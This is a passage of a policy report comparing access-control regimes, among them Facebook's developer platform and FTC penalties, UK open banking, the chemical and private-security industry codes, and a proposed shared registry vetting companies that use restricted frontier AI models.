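After the scandal, Facebook investigated older apps. In September 2019 it said it had suspended tens of thousands of them, linked to about 400 developers. The number of apps is a poor measure of misuse, because many had never gone beyond testing and Facebook suspended some only because their developers didn't answer its questions. But the high number of apps per developer shows why a registry should list the company behind each app, since a developer with dozens of apps loses little when the platform removes one.

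### How a broken promise led to a $5 billion penalty

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that makes a false promise to the public can violate Section 5 even if no law required the promise. A first violation generally leads to an order about future conduct, and breaking that order can lead to a fine.

Facebook had settled its first FTC case in 2012. The FTC had accused it of telling users they could limit posts to friends while sharing those posts with the friends' apps. The order prohibited such misstatements and required a privacy programme, which an outside assessor had to examine every two years.

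The assessments missed a central problem. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook's enforcement depended partly on how much money a developer brought in, and Facebook never told the assessor. An assessor who compares written controls with the company's own description of them can easily overlook such a practice. To find it, someone would have had to compare how Facebook treated large and small advertisers that broke the same rule.

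In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order (FTC, 2019). FTC chairman Joseph Simons put the penalty at about 9% of Facebook's revenue and 23% of its profit for 2018 (Simons, 2019).

The law allowed up to $42,530 per violation, so the $5 billion penalty was the maximum for about 117,600 violations. The government alleged that tens of millions of Americans had relied on the deceptive settings. But a court might have counted violations in several ways. The FTC argued that it would probably not have won more at trial because judges compare penalties with earlier cases. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the settlement.

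The money went to the US Treasury, so the people whose data Kogan sold got none of it. US users later received compensation from a class action that Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled for $725 million in 2022.

Section 5 could also apply to an AI developer that announces strict vetting of its partners but doesn't carry it out. It is much less useful against a developer that makes no specific promises, so companies have a reason to keep their public descriptions vague.

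### What the order requires

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets rules for developers that use Facebook's data in their own apps or websites. Facebook must:

- make each developer certify every year that it follows the platform's terms, and state why it needs each type of data
- end the access of a developer that doesn't certify and fails to correct this within 30 days
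- monitor compliance with manual reviews and automated scans, and test it at least once a year
- punish violations only according to their seriousness, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law
- report to the FTC within 30 days of confirming that a developer has misused the data of 500 or more users

The fourth rule prohibits Facebook from treating big advertisers more leniently. The annual certificates have the same weakness as Kogan's, which is that a dishonest developer can sign one. The yearly tests therefore matter more. Certification still helps find abandoned apps, because their developers won't bother to reply.

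An independent assessor must examine the privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chooses the assessor but needs the FTC's approval. The assessor may not rely mainly on what management tells it. Mark Zuckerberg must also personally certify that Facebook complies with the order, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC.

The order leaves Facebook to decide whom to admit. By 2021, most developers used public APIs, while others could get data through partner APIs that required separate approval.

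### The 90-day promise

In April 2018, Facebook sought to reassure users after the scandal by barring an app from collecting more non-public data about anyone who had not used it for 90 days. The app could keep the data it already had.

For more than two years, the limit did not cover every request. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, an app could use an active user's login token to request data about a friend whose own permission had expired, because Facebook's software did not apply the 90-day check to that kind of request. An engineer noticed the flaw on 16 June 2020, and Facebook told the FTC 13 days later.

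Once again the data leaked through friends. But this time nobody appears to have intended it, and Facebook reported the problem itself.

The FTC maintains that the false promise violated Section 5 and both of its orders. Meta denies violating any order. In 2023 the FTC moved to reopen the settlement and add restrictions, and the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) concluded that the agency had the power to do so. An appeals court let Meta's challenge go forward in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking a court to reject Meta's attempt to stop the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). A regulator can therefore punish a broken promise severely, but doing so may take years.

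### How a firm joins open banking

Open banking began as a way to make British banks compete. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest to build common APIs. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 gave customers the right to let regulated companies read information from their online accounts or start payments from them.

A budgeting app that wants to read a customer's transactions goes through these steps:

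1. The company behind it applies to the FCA for registration. It describes its business and its security arrangements, names its managers and shows that it has professional indemnity insurance. A company that also wants to start payments needs full authorisation, which adds a capital requirement and checks on major owners.
2. The FCA decides within three months of receiving a complete application. A refused applicant can challenge the decision before a tribunal.
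3. The company enrols in the Open Banking Directory, which confirms its identity and its permission from the FCA. The nine banks set up and paid for the body that runs the directory, now called Open Banking Limited, under the CMA's order.
4. The company obtains digital certificates and registers its software with each bank.
5. The customer chooses a bank in the app, logs in on the bank's own page and approves the access.

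A bank is not allowed to refuse the company on the grounds that the two have no contract. The company therefore needs only one approval to deal with every bank, whereas a security firm that wants access to restricted AI models has to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic separately.

### What the bank's system checks

A digital certificate is a signed electronic file that links the company's identity to a cryptographic key. Only the company should hold the secret half of that key. When the app's server opens a connection, the bank's server checks that a trusted issuer signed the certificate and that it hasn't expired or been withdrawn. The app's server must then prove that it holds the secret half of the key. The bank also confirms that the company's permission covers the request, because a company registered only to read accounts may not start a payment.

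Each request also carries an access token, which represents the customer's approval. The UK's technical standard ties the token to the certificate, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it. Someone who also steals the secret key can impersonate the company until the issuer revokes the certificate.

The certificate identifies the company that is connecting but can't show what the company will do with the data, so the FCA still has to supervise its conduct.

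Since 2022, account information companies have also had to ask customers every 90 days to confirm that they want the access to continue. If a customer doesn't reply, the company must stop collecting the data. Facebook's limit was also 90 days, but it was a promise about Facebook's own software, while the UK rule binds the company that reads the data.

### Removal, refunds and complaints

The FCA can restrict or cancel a company's permission. The directory can then withdraw the company's status, and the company fails the next check at every bank. How quickly this works depends on how often banks update their information, because a bank using an old answer may keep serving a company that has lost its permission.

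A bank may block a company only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must tell the FCA when it does. This protects companies from banks that want to shut out competitors, but it also stops a bank from blocking a company because of a suspicion it cannot justify.

If a customer did not authorise a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if another company started the payment. If that company was responsible, it must compensate the bank, and it has to prove that its own part of the process was not at fault. The customer can lose up to £35 in some cases, and more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Separate rules cover customers who are tricked into approving a payment themselves.

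Under this arrangement, the customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The insurance requirement makes the bank more likely to recover its money. By contrast, how much OpenAI can recover under its indemnity clause depends on the customer's own assets.

Customers can complain to the company, which normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about payment services. They can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the company if the customer accepts it. Claims over misused data are harder to settle than claims over missing payments, because a bank statement doesn't show the amount lost.

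### Scale and failures of open banking

Open banking works at a large scale. Open Banking Limited announced in July 2025 that the system had passed 15 million users, and there appears to be no public case of data misuse in it comparable to Cambridge Analytica's.

UK open banking has had other failures. Five of the nine banks missed the launch deadline of January 2018. After Brexit, British companies could no longer rely on the European certificates they had used, so the FCA had to change its rules to allow alternatives. In 2021 an independent investigation criticised the governance and working culture of the body that ran the directory, and the body's chair resigned.

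The law also leaves a gap similar to the one Kogan used. An account information company may pass a customer's data to someone else, such as a mortgage lender, if the customer agrees, and the recipient does not need to be in the directory. Data protection law still applies to the recipient, but no bank checks its certificate because it gets the data from the account information company.

The certificate also doesn't identify consumer apps that connect through a regulated company as its agents. It identifies the regulated company, which is responsible for those agents. The FCA lists the agents.

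### The differences that matter

| | Facebook before 2015 | UK open banking |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits companies | Facebook, after the developer ticks a box | The FCA, after reviewing an application |
| What a request proves | That Facebook has given the app access | That the company holds a valid certificate and the customer has approved |
| Who pays for harm | Nobody automatically; Facebook paid after investigations and lawsuits | The bank refunds unauthorised payments and can recover the money from the company at fault |
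| Whether the gatekeeper profits from admitting more | Yes, through growth and advertising | No; banks must provide the required access without a contract, and the FCA has no sales to gain |

The last row explains much of the others. Facebook was tempted to admit too many developers, because apps brought it users and advertising and turning a developer away could cost it money. British banks would probably admit too few companies if left to decide for themselves, because some of those in the directory compete with them. An outside regulator helps with both problems, but it needs funding for staff who can assess the applications.

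Banks have to refund losses caused by companies they did not choose, but they have the right to recover the money from those companies. Banks might still reasonably object to the arrangement, though the right to recover the money resolves most of this objection as long as the company's insurance covers the loss.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of statute versus contract, because British banks already had a regulator, secure logins and a legal duty to refund stolen money, while Facebook was building a new kind of business. The most important difference may be that Facebook's API let one person's approval release data about hundreds of others, which is a separate issue from how apps were admitted. Open banking has no equivalent, so if 270,000 bank customers approved a dishonest app, it could read their accounts, including the names of some people they had paid, but not their friends'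 accounts.

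## Industry codes for chemical makers and private security firms

The law lets the FCA remove a company from open banking. Trade associations have no such power, but some require companies to accept a code of conduct before joining. The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, has existed long enough that economists have compared members' pollution and accidents with those of other companies. A newer code for private security firms has attracted less research, but some clients now hire only firms that have joined it.

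### The code that followed Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people who lived near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the large companies realised they could do little about this on their own.

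In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 members, which together produced most of the industry's output. Each member accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices for matters such as emergency planning, transport and pollution. Every year each member's chief executive had to sign the company's assessment of its own progress.

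The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify the size of the reduction. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Nobody from outside had to verify the assessments. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that antitrust law often restricts how competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. Responsible Care therefore had the binding terms of a registry but no ongoing outside check.

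### Why a polluter might want to join

A code like this can appeal most to companies with poor records, a problem that economists call adverse selection. These companies have more to gain from a respectable membership than clean ones do, because regulators and campaigners are more likely to target them. If they have an accident, they can argue that they followed accepted industry practice.

A company may also spend less on pollution control, without anyone noticing, once membership has eased the outside pressure on it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, known as moral hazard, along with free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it.

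That shared reputation seems to have helped the companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its own scheme. So the scheme may have protected its members whether or not they polluted less.

Some scholars expected Responsible Care to work without penalties. Executives might be ashamed to report poor progress in front of their peers, and companies could learn from each other at the thousands of meetings the association held each year. On this view, it's good if the dirtiest companies join, because they have the most to learn, and the program should be judged by whether they improve afterwards.

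### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Then they calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and line of business, and compared that with what the plant had reported.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, which fits adverse selection. Over the next six years, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 across companies. Over six years, that gap would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

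King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies changed status in those years (membership in the sample grew only from 130 to 160), so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, but it is much weaker evidence that the programme slowed them down.

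Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. This difference may have arisen because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies that had stayed out, or because members reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

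Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If local politicians in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up its plant there, for example, Dow has more reason to join. Joining makes all its plants members, including one in Louisiana that the politicians never mentioned. A change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is therefore more likely to come from membership itself. The comparison fails if Dow's engineers in New Jersey pass on what they learn to Louisiana, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this kind of problem.

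The version of the study published in 2013 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across all the plants, so an increase of that size would offset roughly four years of the decline. An earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most calculations and an increase of 7 to 9% in a few. The size of the increase depends heavily on the data and method, but neither version found that members cut their pollution relative to similar non-members.

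### Why accidents may have fallen

Members' plants, however, had more serious accidents than other plants. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They found 1.59 a year per 100 plants among members, compared with 1.12 among non-members. But if companies with dangerous plants were more likely to join, the programme could still have made those plants safer.

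Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a feature of US air pollution law to estimate the programme's effect on accidents. Companies that released a lot of certain hazardous pollutants had to cut them whether they joined or not, so the programme's pollution code cost them less. That gave them a reason to join that should have had little to do with accidents such as falls or tank explosions. The researchers estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants and would have had 4.31 outside the programme, a reduction of 69%.

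A reduction that large is hard to believe because it implies that, without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as the non-members' plants in the same data. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods point to fewer accidents, but the smaller figure seems more plausible.

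Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think accidents fell and pollution didn't because preventing accidents cost companies less and saved them more. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful, which saves money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and no law required companies to cut their emissions of some of the chemicals. In the earlier condition p × L > G, the gain from cheating (G) is small when keeping the promise already saves the company money.

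The same probably applies to companies with access to restricted AI models. They have their own reasons to protect their API keys from thieves, but less reason to turn away a customer who offers to pay for a share of their access.

### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was answering its critics with a new management system that had replaced the codes and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

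Two studies tested whether members' plants improved more than other plants after third-party certification was introduced. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents.

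| Study | Sample | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants | 1987–1996 | Members' emissions improved more slowly; not significant in the stricter test |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, published version | 3,278 plants | 1988–2001 | Emissions 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants | 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 with matching |
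| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants | 1996–2010 | No detectable effect of certification on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants | 1996–2010 | No detectable effect of certification on accidents |

These results are surprising, because the lack of outside checks had looked like the programme's main weakness. One likely explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, confirming only that each company had procedures and followed them. A dirty plant can pass such an audit if its procedures don't limit emissions. The studies may also have missed small effects, especially on accidents, which are rare.

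King has been more positive about the programme's progress. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The two certification studies give little support to that view, at least for emissions and accidents.

### How security companies join their code

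Private security companies guard mines, embassies and ships, often in countries where the police and courts are weak. Companies that sign the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers promise to respect human rights and humanitarian law, and to set up a complaints procedure. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), a non-profit body in Geneva, oversees the code.

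The chemical association belongs to its industry alone, but governments, companies and civil society groups share control of ICoCA, with four of the 12 board seats each. In 2025, its committee for certification, monitoring and complaints had two members from each group, so companies helped judge their competitors but couldn't outvote the other two groups.

Industry directors could still hold up a decision, because the board needs at least two directors from each group to pass a resolution. In April 2026 it could not formally adopt anything because it was short of industry directors, according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Nothing suggests that they stayed away on purpose, but a group could delay an expulsion by doing so.

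Companies can join as affiliates, transitional members or certified members. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 70 affiliates, 22 transitional members and 85 certified members at the start of November 2025. By April the total had risen from 177 to 189, and more than half were certified. Many companies start at a lower level and move up. Some stay affiliates because they can't get an outside auditor to certify them under an international (ISO) standard or because their clients don't ask for certification.

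These levels reduce one problem with Responsible Care, which gave good and bad performers the same badge, because a client can insist on a certified company. A client that asks only for "membership" may still get a company that has not yet met the full standard.

### Monitoring, complaints and removals

ICoCA monitors companies through remote tracking, compulsory reports, site visits and its civil society members, which numbered 60 in late 2025. Its resources look limited for this work. The April minutes list 14 staff present, two of them interns, while the companies operate in 97 countries and ten maritime areas.

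A site visit can add useful evidence, as a review in Tanzania shows. In April 2024, UN human rights experts wrote about alleged abuses at the North Mara mine, run by the mining company Barrick, and mentioned the certified security company that guards it. ICoCA visited in December and spoke to guards, mine managers, police officers, civil society groups and local people. It found no credible evidence that the security company had taken part in abuses.

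That finding covers only the private guards, because ICoCA had no remit to investigate the police. ICoCA shared its detailed report and recommendations only with the security company and Barrick, so outsiders have just a summary. Even so, interviews with people who live near the mine are much better evidence than a company's signed statement, which was all Facebook had when it asked Cambridge Analytica to delete its data.

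In 2025 ICoCA received nine complaints about security companies and had seven active compliance concerns. It received another nine complaints about other kinds of organisations and did not accept them. The annual report gives few details about what the complaints alleged or how they ended.

It is also unclear how many companies ICoCA removes. The annual report gives zero terminated memberships for 2025, but ICoCA's *Membership Update Q3 2025* (2025) lists two companies as "terminated" between July and September. The annual figure might leave out companies removed for administrative reasons, such as unpaid fees, but neither document explains the difference. ICoCA does not appear to publish a running total of suspensions or removals.

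Even two removals would be only about 1% of the companies. Staff told the board that serious problems are rare when companies renew their certification, because ICoCA has been monitoring them all along. That may be right, but an undemanding check would also find few serious problems. ICoCA also collects membership fees from the companies it monitors, which gives it some reason to keep them as members.

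No study appears to have compared the conduct of ICoCA's members with that of similar non-members. Such a study would be difficult because security companies don't have to report abuses to a public database, as American factories must do with their emissions.

### Buyers who require membership

Companies can lose contracts if they don't belong to ICoCA, which gives it an advantage that Responsible Care seems to have largely lacked. Staff told the board in April that ICoCA's growth came largely from tender requirements, and estimated that clients drive about 90% of demand. Clients in Iraq and Somalia increasingly require certification, and Iraq now has more member companies than any other country.

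Swiss embassies have required certification by the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in their security contracts, and since 2015 Swiss law has required companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the association's code. In the private sector, every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline must belong to ICoCA. The energy company TotalEnergies has also let ICoCA visit its operations in Uganda, which ICoCA's communications head said would not have happened several years ago.

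Requirements like these raise L, the loss to a company that ICoCA expels. A security firm that relies on one pipeline contract for most of its income could lose that income. The client ends the contract, so ICoCA doesn't have to fine the firm or go to court.

The pressure is uneven, though, because a company whose clients never mention the code loses little by leaving. Large certified companies also subcontract work to smaller firms, and ICoCA has made better oversight of these relationships a priority. AI developers have the same problem with their partners' contractors.

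Clients may not always want strict enforcement either. If only one certified company can guard a remote site, expelling it would leave the client without guards, so the client might prefer that ICoCA give the company another chance. Many clients are observers at ICoCA, a status with no formal terms of reference. In April, the board discussed whether to ask them for clearer evidence of their commitment, such as a mention of ICoCA in their purchasing documents.

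Clients can require membership only if they can check it. ICoCA publishes its current members on its website. Companies that hire security testers can't check membership of OpenAI's cyber programme this way, because its full membership list isn't public.

### When companies keep their promises

Purchasing rules may also bring in reluctant members. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites were more likely to keep that promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when the sites had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

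The last result makes adverse selection more worrying, since the companies with the most to gain from joining may be the least likely to change. The finding about threats suggests that a company that joins only to win a contract needs closer monitoring than one that volunteers, though it applies less clearly to purchasing rules, because losing a tender is not the same as being punished by a regulator.

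The American nuclear industry had such monitoring through its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss. It twice gave its assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute could therefore be shut down by the government as well as lose its membership.

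King and Lenox caution that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. AI developers would find the nuclear industry's approach hard to copy because they compete fiercely and have far more customers than there are nuclear operators.

Still, the nuclear case helps explain why certification did so little for Responsible Care. An outside check deters a company only if it measures the conduct that matters and a bad result has consequences. Expulsion hurts only if a buyer or regulator requires membership. Security firms' clients increasingly require ICoCA membership, but with at most two removals reported in 2025, it is hard to tell whether companies believe ICoCA would expel them.

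A developer's registry gives members access to a model they can't otherwise use, so it doesn't need outside buyers to make membership valuable. That advantage lasts only until a competitor offers a similar model on easier terms.

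## A single registry shared by AI developers

A company that loses its place in OpenAI's cyber programme can apply to Anthropic's the next day. With a shared registry, the two developers could warn each other about partners that break the terms. They could also rely on the same checks, so companies would not have to prove the same facts twice. No such registry appears to exist for users of frontier models, but researchers have proposed parts of one, and the US government once proposed something similar for cloud companies.

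### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify their largest AI customers. The threshold could be the amount of computing used to train a model like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million.

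The provider would record the customer's legal status, directors, main owners and planned use, and anyone to whom the customer sublet the machines. It would also track how much computing the customer used, which it already measures for billing, without reading the customer's data. It would report high-risk customers to the government.

The idea came from banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers also became more evasive, for example by splitting large sums into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a project among several compute providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information.

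The scheme covers only companies that train models, so someone using a hosted model to attack a hospital would never come near its threshold for registration. Its list of records would work well in a registry of model users, but that registry would need a different threshold.

The Commerce Department proposed a related rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. It would also have required providers to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models, as Lawfare explained.

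The rule does not appear to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Part of the rule rested on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Proposals for model users

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers could vet users of dual-use capabilities (those that can help or harm) much as banks vet customers. A month later, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access", or deciding who gets which cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default.

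Proposals in biology describe verification in more detail. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own users and take responsibility for vetting them. Software would then screen the genetic sequences a model produces and look for activity that does not fit the user's declared research.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes basing the checks on both the tool's risk and the type of access. Someone who calls a model through an API could face easier checks than someone who downloads it, because the host can monitor API users and cut them off. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends reserving some material for verified scientists, but notes that nobody has systematically deployed a way to verify them for AI biosecurity.

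These proposals mostly cover what a single developer or host should check. They don't address what happens when two competing developers disagree about the same customer, which is the harder part of sharing a registry.

### What an entry would record

To illustrate one design, suppose a 12-person security-testing firm in Nairobi wants access to restricted models from two developers. It applies once to a registry, which verifies the facts about the firm. Each developer then decides for itself whether to grant access.

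| What the entry records | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Legal name, registration number and current status | Anyone who looks the firm up by name |
| Permission to resell access | Anyone who looks the firm up by name |
| Directors, main owners and their identity documents | Registry staff |
| Verified purpose, and dates of the last and next checks | Developers to which the firm has applied |
| Suspensions, reasons and appeals | The firm, and developers to which it has applied |
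| The public key that verifies the firm's signature | Participating developers and cloud companies |

A bank could confirm the firm's status before hiring it, but nobody could download the full list to look for accounts worth stealing. If the firm's ownership changed, it would have ten days to tell the registry, which would check the new owners. Checking them would be no easier for the registry than it is for Anthropic today.

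### How the credential works

The registry would give the firm a credential, a signed electronic statement of its identity and approved access, valid for 24 hours. The firm's software would send this credential with every request and sign the request with a secret key. The server receiving the request would then:

1. confirm that the registry signed the credential and that it has not expired
2. use the firm's public key to confirm that the firm signed the request
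3. compare the requested model with the firm's approved access
4. look for the firm on a list of emergency suspensions, updated every few minutes

If any check failed, the server would refuse access to the restricted model. On Bedrock, AWS could run the checks, so a ban would also work against customers whom the developer never deals with directly.

The checks would add very little delay. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry of keys for companies managed by AI agents, and estimates that verifying a signature would take milliseconds. Nguyen (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a related system in which each organisation issues credentials for its own agents and accepts those of its peers. The security checks added about 174 microseconds per request and raised the share of simulated attacks contained from 43% to 84%, so about one in six were still not contained.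 Those attacks targeted AI agents, but a registry's credential would have a similar limit because, like an open banking certificate, it can't show what the sender intends.

If the registry went offline, developers could continue to accept credentials until they expired, but a firm banned during the outage might keep its access for up to a day.

### Resellers and auditors

If the Nairobi firm wanted to let clients prompt a restricted model directly, it would need permission to resell. Flow-down terms would require it to verify each client, attach a separate number to each client's requests, and cut off a client within an hour of being told to. Clients would have to promise not to pass their access on.

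Software could reject any reseller request without a client number, but a dishonest reseller could use one honest client's number for all its clients. The proposed cloud rule would have prohibited US providers from supplying foreign resellers without making all reasonable efforts to ensure compliance, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024). What counts as reasonable would be easy to dispute. An auditor could test a reseller more directly by trying to buy access under an invented company name and seeing whether the reseller asks for documents.

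The registry should choose the auditors and pay them from members' fees, so that a partner can't pick a lenient one. California's 2026 law on registering AI auditors, AB 1405, could help the registry find candidates, though a registered auditor may not know how to catch a dishonest reseller.

Developers need checking too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors should verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to their non-public information. These auditors could also compare how a developer treats large and small partners that break the same term, which Facebook's assessors failed to do.

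### How a ban would spread

Suppose three developers each have a 40% chance of catching a particular malicious partner in a year. If they keep separate lists, the chance that all three catch it is 0.4^3, or about 6%. If one developer's ban applies everywhere, the chance that the partner loses all its access is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78%. In the earlier condition p × L > G, sharing raises the loss L, because a banned partner can't move to a competitor, and it raises the chance p of that loss.

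A shared registry would also spread mistakes. Suppose three developers each wrongly suspend 1% of honest partners a year, and their mistakes are independent. With separate lists, an honest partner has a one-in-a-million chance of losing access to all three developers' restricted models in a given year. If a suspension by one developer automatically applied at the other two, the chance would be 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, which is nearly 300 of every 10,000 honest partners.

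Sharing the warning and letting each developer decide whether to suspend the firm would be safer than an automatic ban. The developer that found the misuse would suspend the firm immediately and send its evidence to the registry. The registry would alert the firm's other suppliers, which would review their own traffic. The registry would remove the firm only after giving it a chance to respond, except in simple cases such as forged identity documents. This would catch fewer malicious partners than an automatic ban, but an innocent firm would usually keep some access.

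Egan and Heim suggest that developers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

### How a firm would appeal

Within a day of a suspension, the Nairobi firm would learn which term it had allegedly broken and when. It could answer with its own logs or a client's written permission for a test. A reviewer with no ties to the developers would decide within five working days whether the suspension should stand in the meantime, and a panel of three would make a final decision within 30 days. If the evidence was secret, a panel member with security clearance could read it and give the firm a summary.

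If the firm won, the registry would have to correct every warning it had sent. The panel could restore the firm's entry but could not force a developer to sell to the firm. Without that limit, the registry would decide who gets the models, and developers would probably refuse to join.

### Developers and the Cursor decision

A developer could run the registry itself. The developer sees how customers use its models, can suspend their access within minutes, and has the technical staff to judge a suspicious request. The main weakness is that the developer may compete with the companies it judges.

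Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, offered models from several developers, including OpenAI. In June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia. SpaceX had already combined with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

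On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access, and proposed doing so on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but would not supply Cursor with future models.

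These are serious reasons, if OpenAI's account is right. But in the announcement OpenAI doesn't accuse Cursor itself of anything, and it praises Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together. The cutoff also helps OpenAI's own coding product. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that the decision makes model access "a competitive instrument".

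IDC also notes that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. This fits OpenAI's stated concern fairly well, since each programmer then has a direct contract with OpenAI. It also fits the competitive explanation, because using a key is less convenient than choosing a model from Cursor's menu. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. An independent registry could have checked the new owner and published whether Cursor still met the conditions, although OpenAI could have refused to supply Cursor anyway.

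### Other possible operators

An industry body could combine evidence that no single developer has. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has an information-sharing agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about how the agreement works. The Forum would be a poor judge of Cursor, because several of its members sell competing coding tools and SpaceX is not a member. Independent directors, like those of the security industry's association, would reduce this problem.

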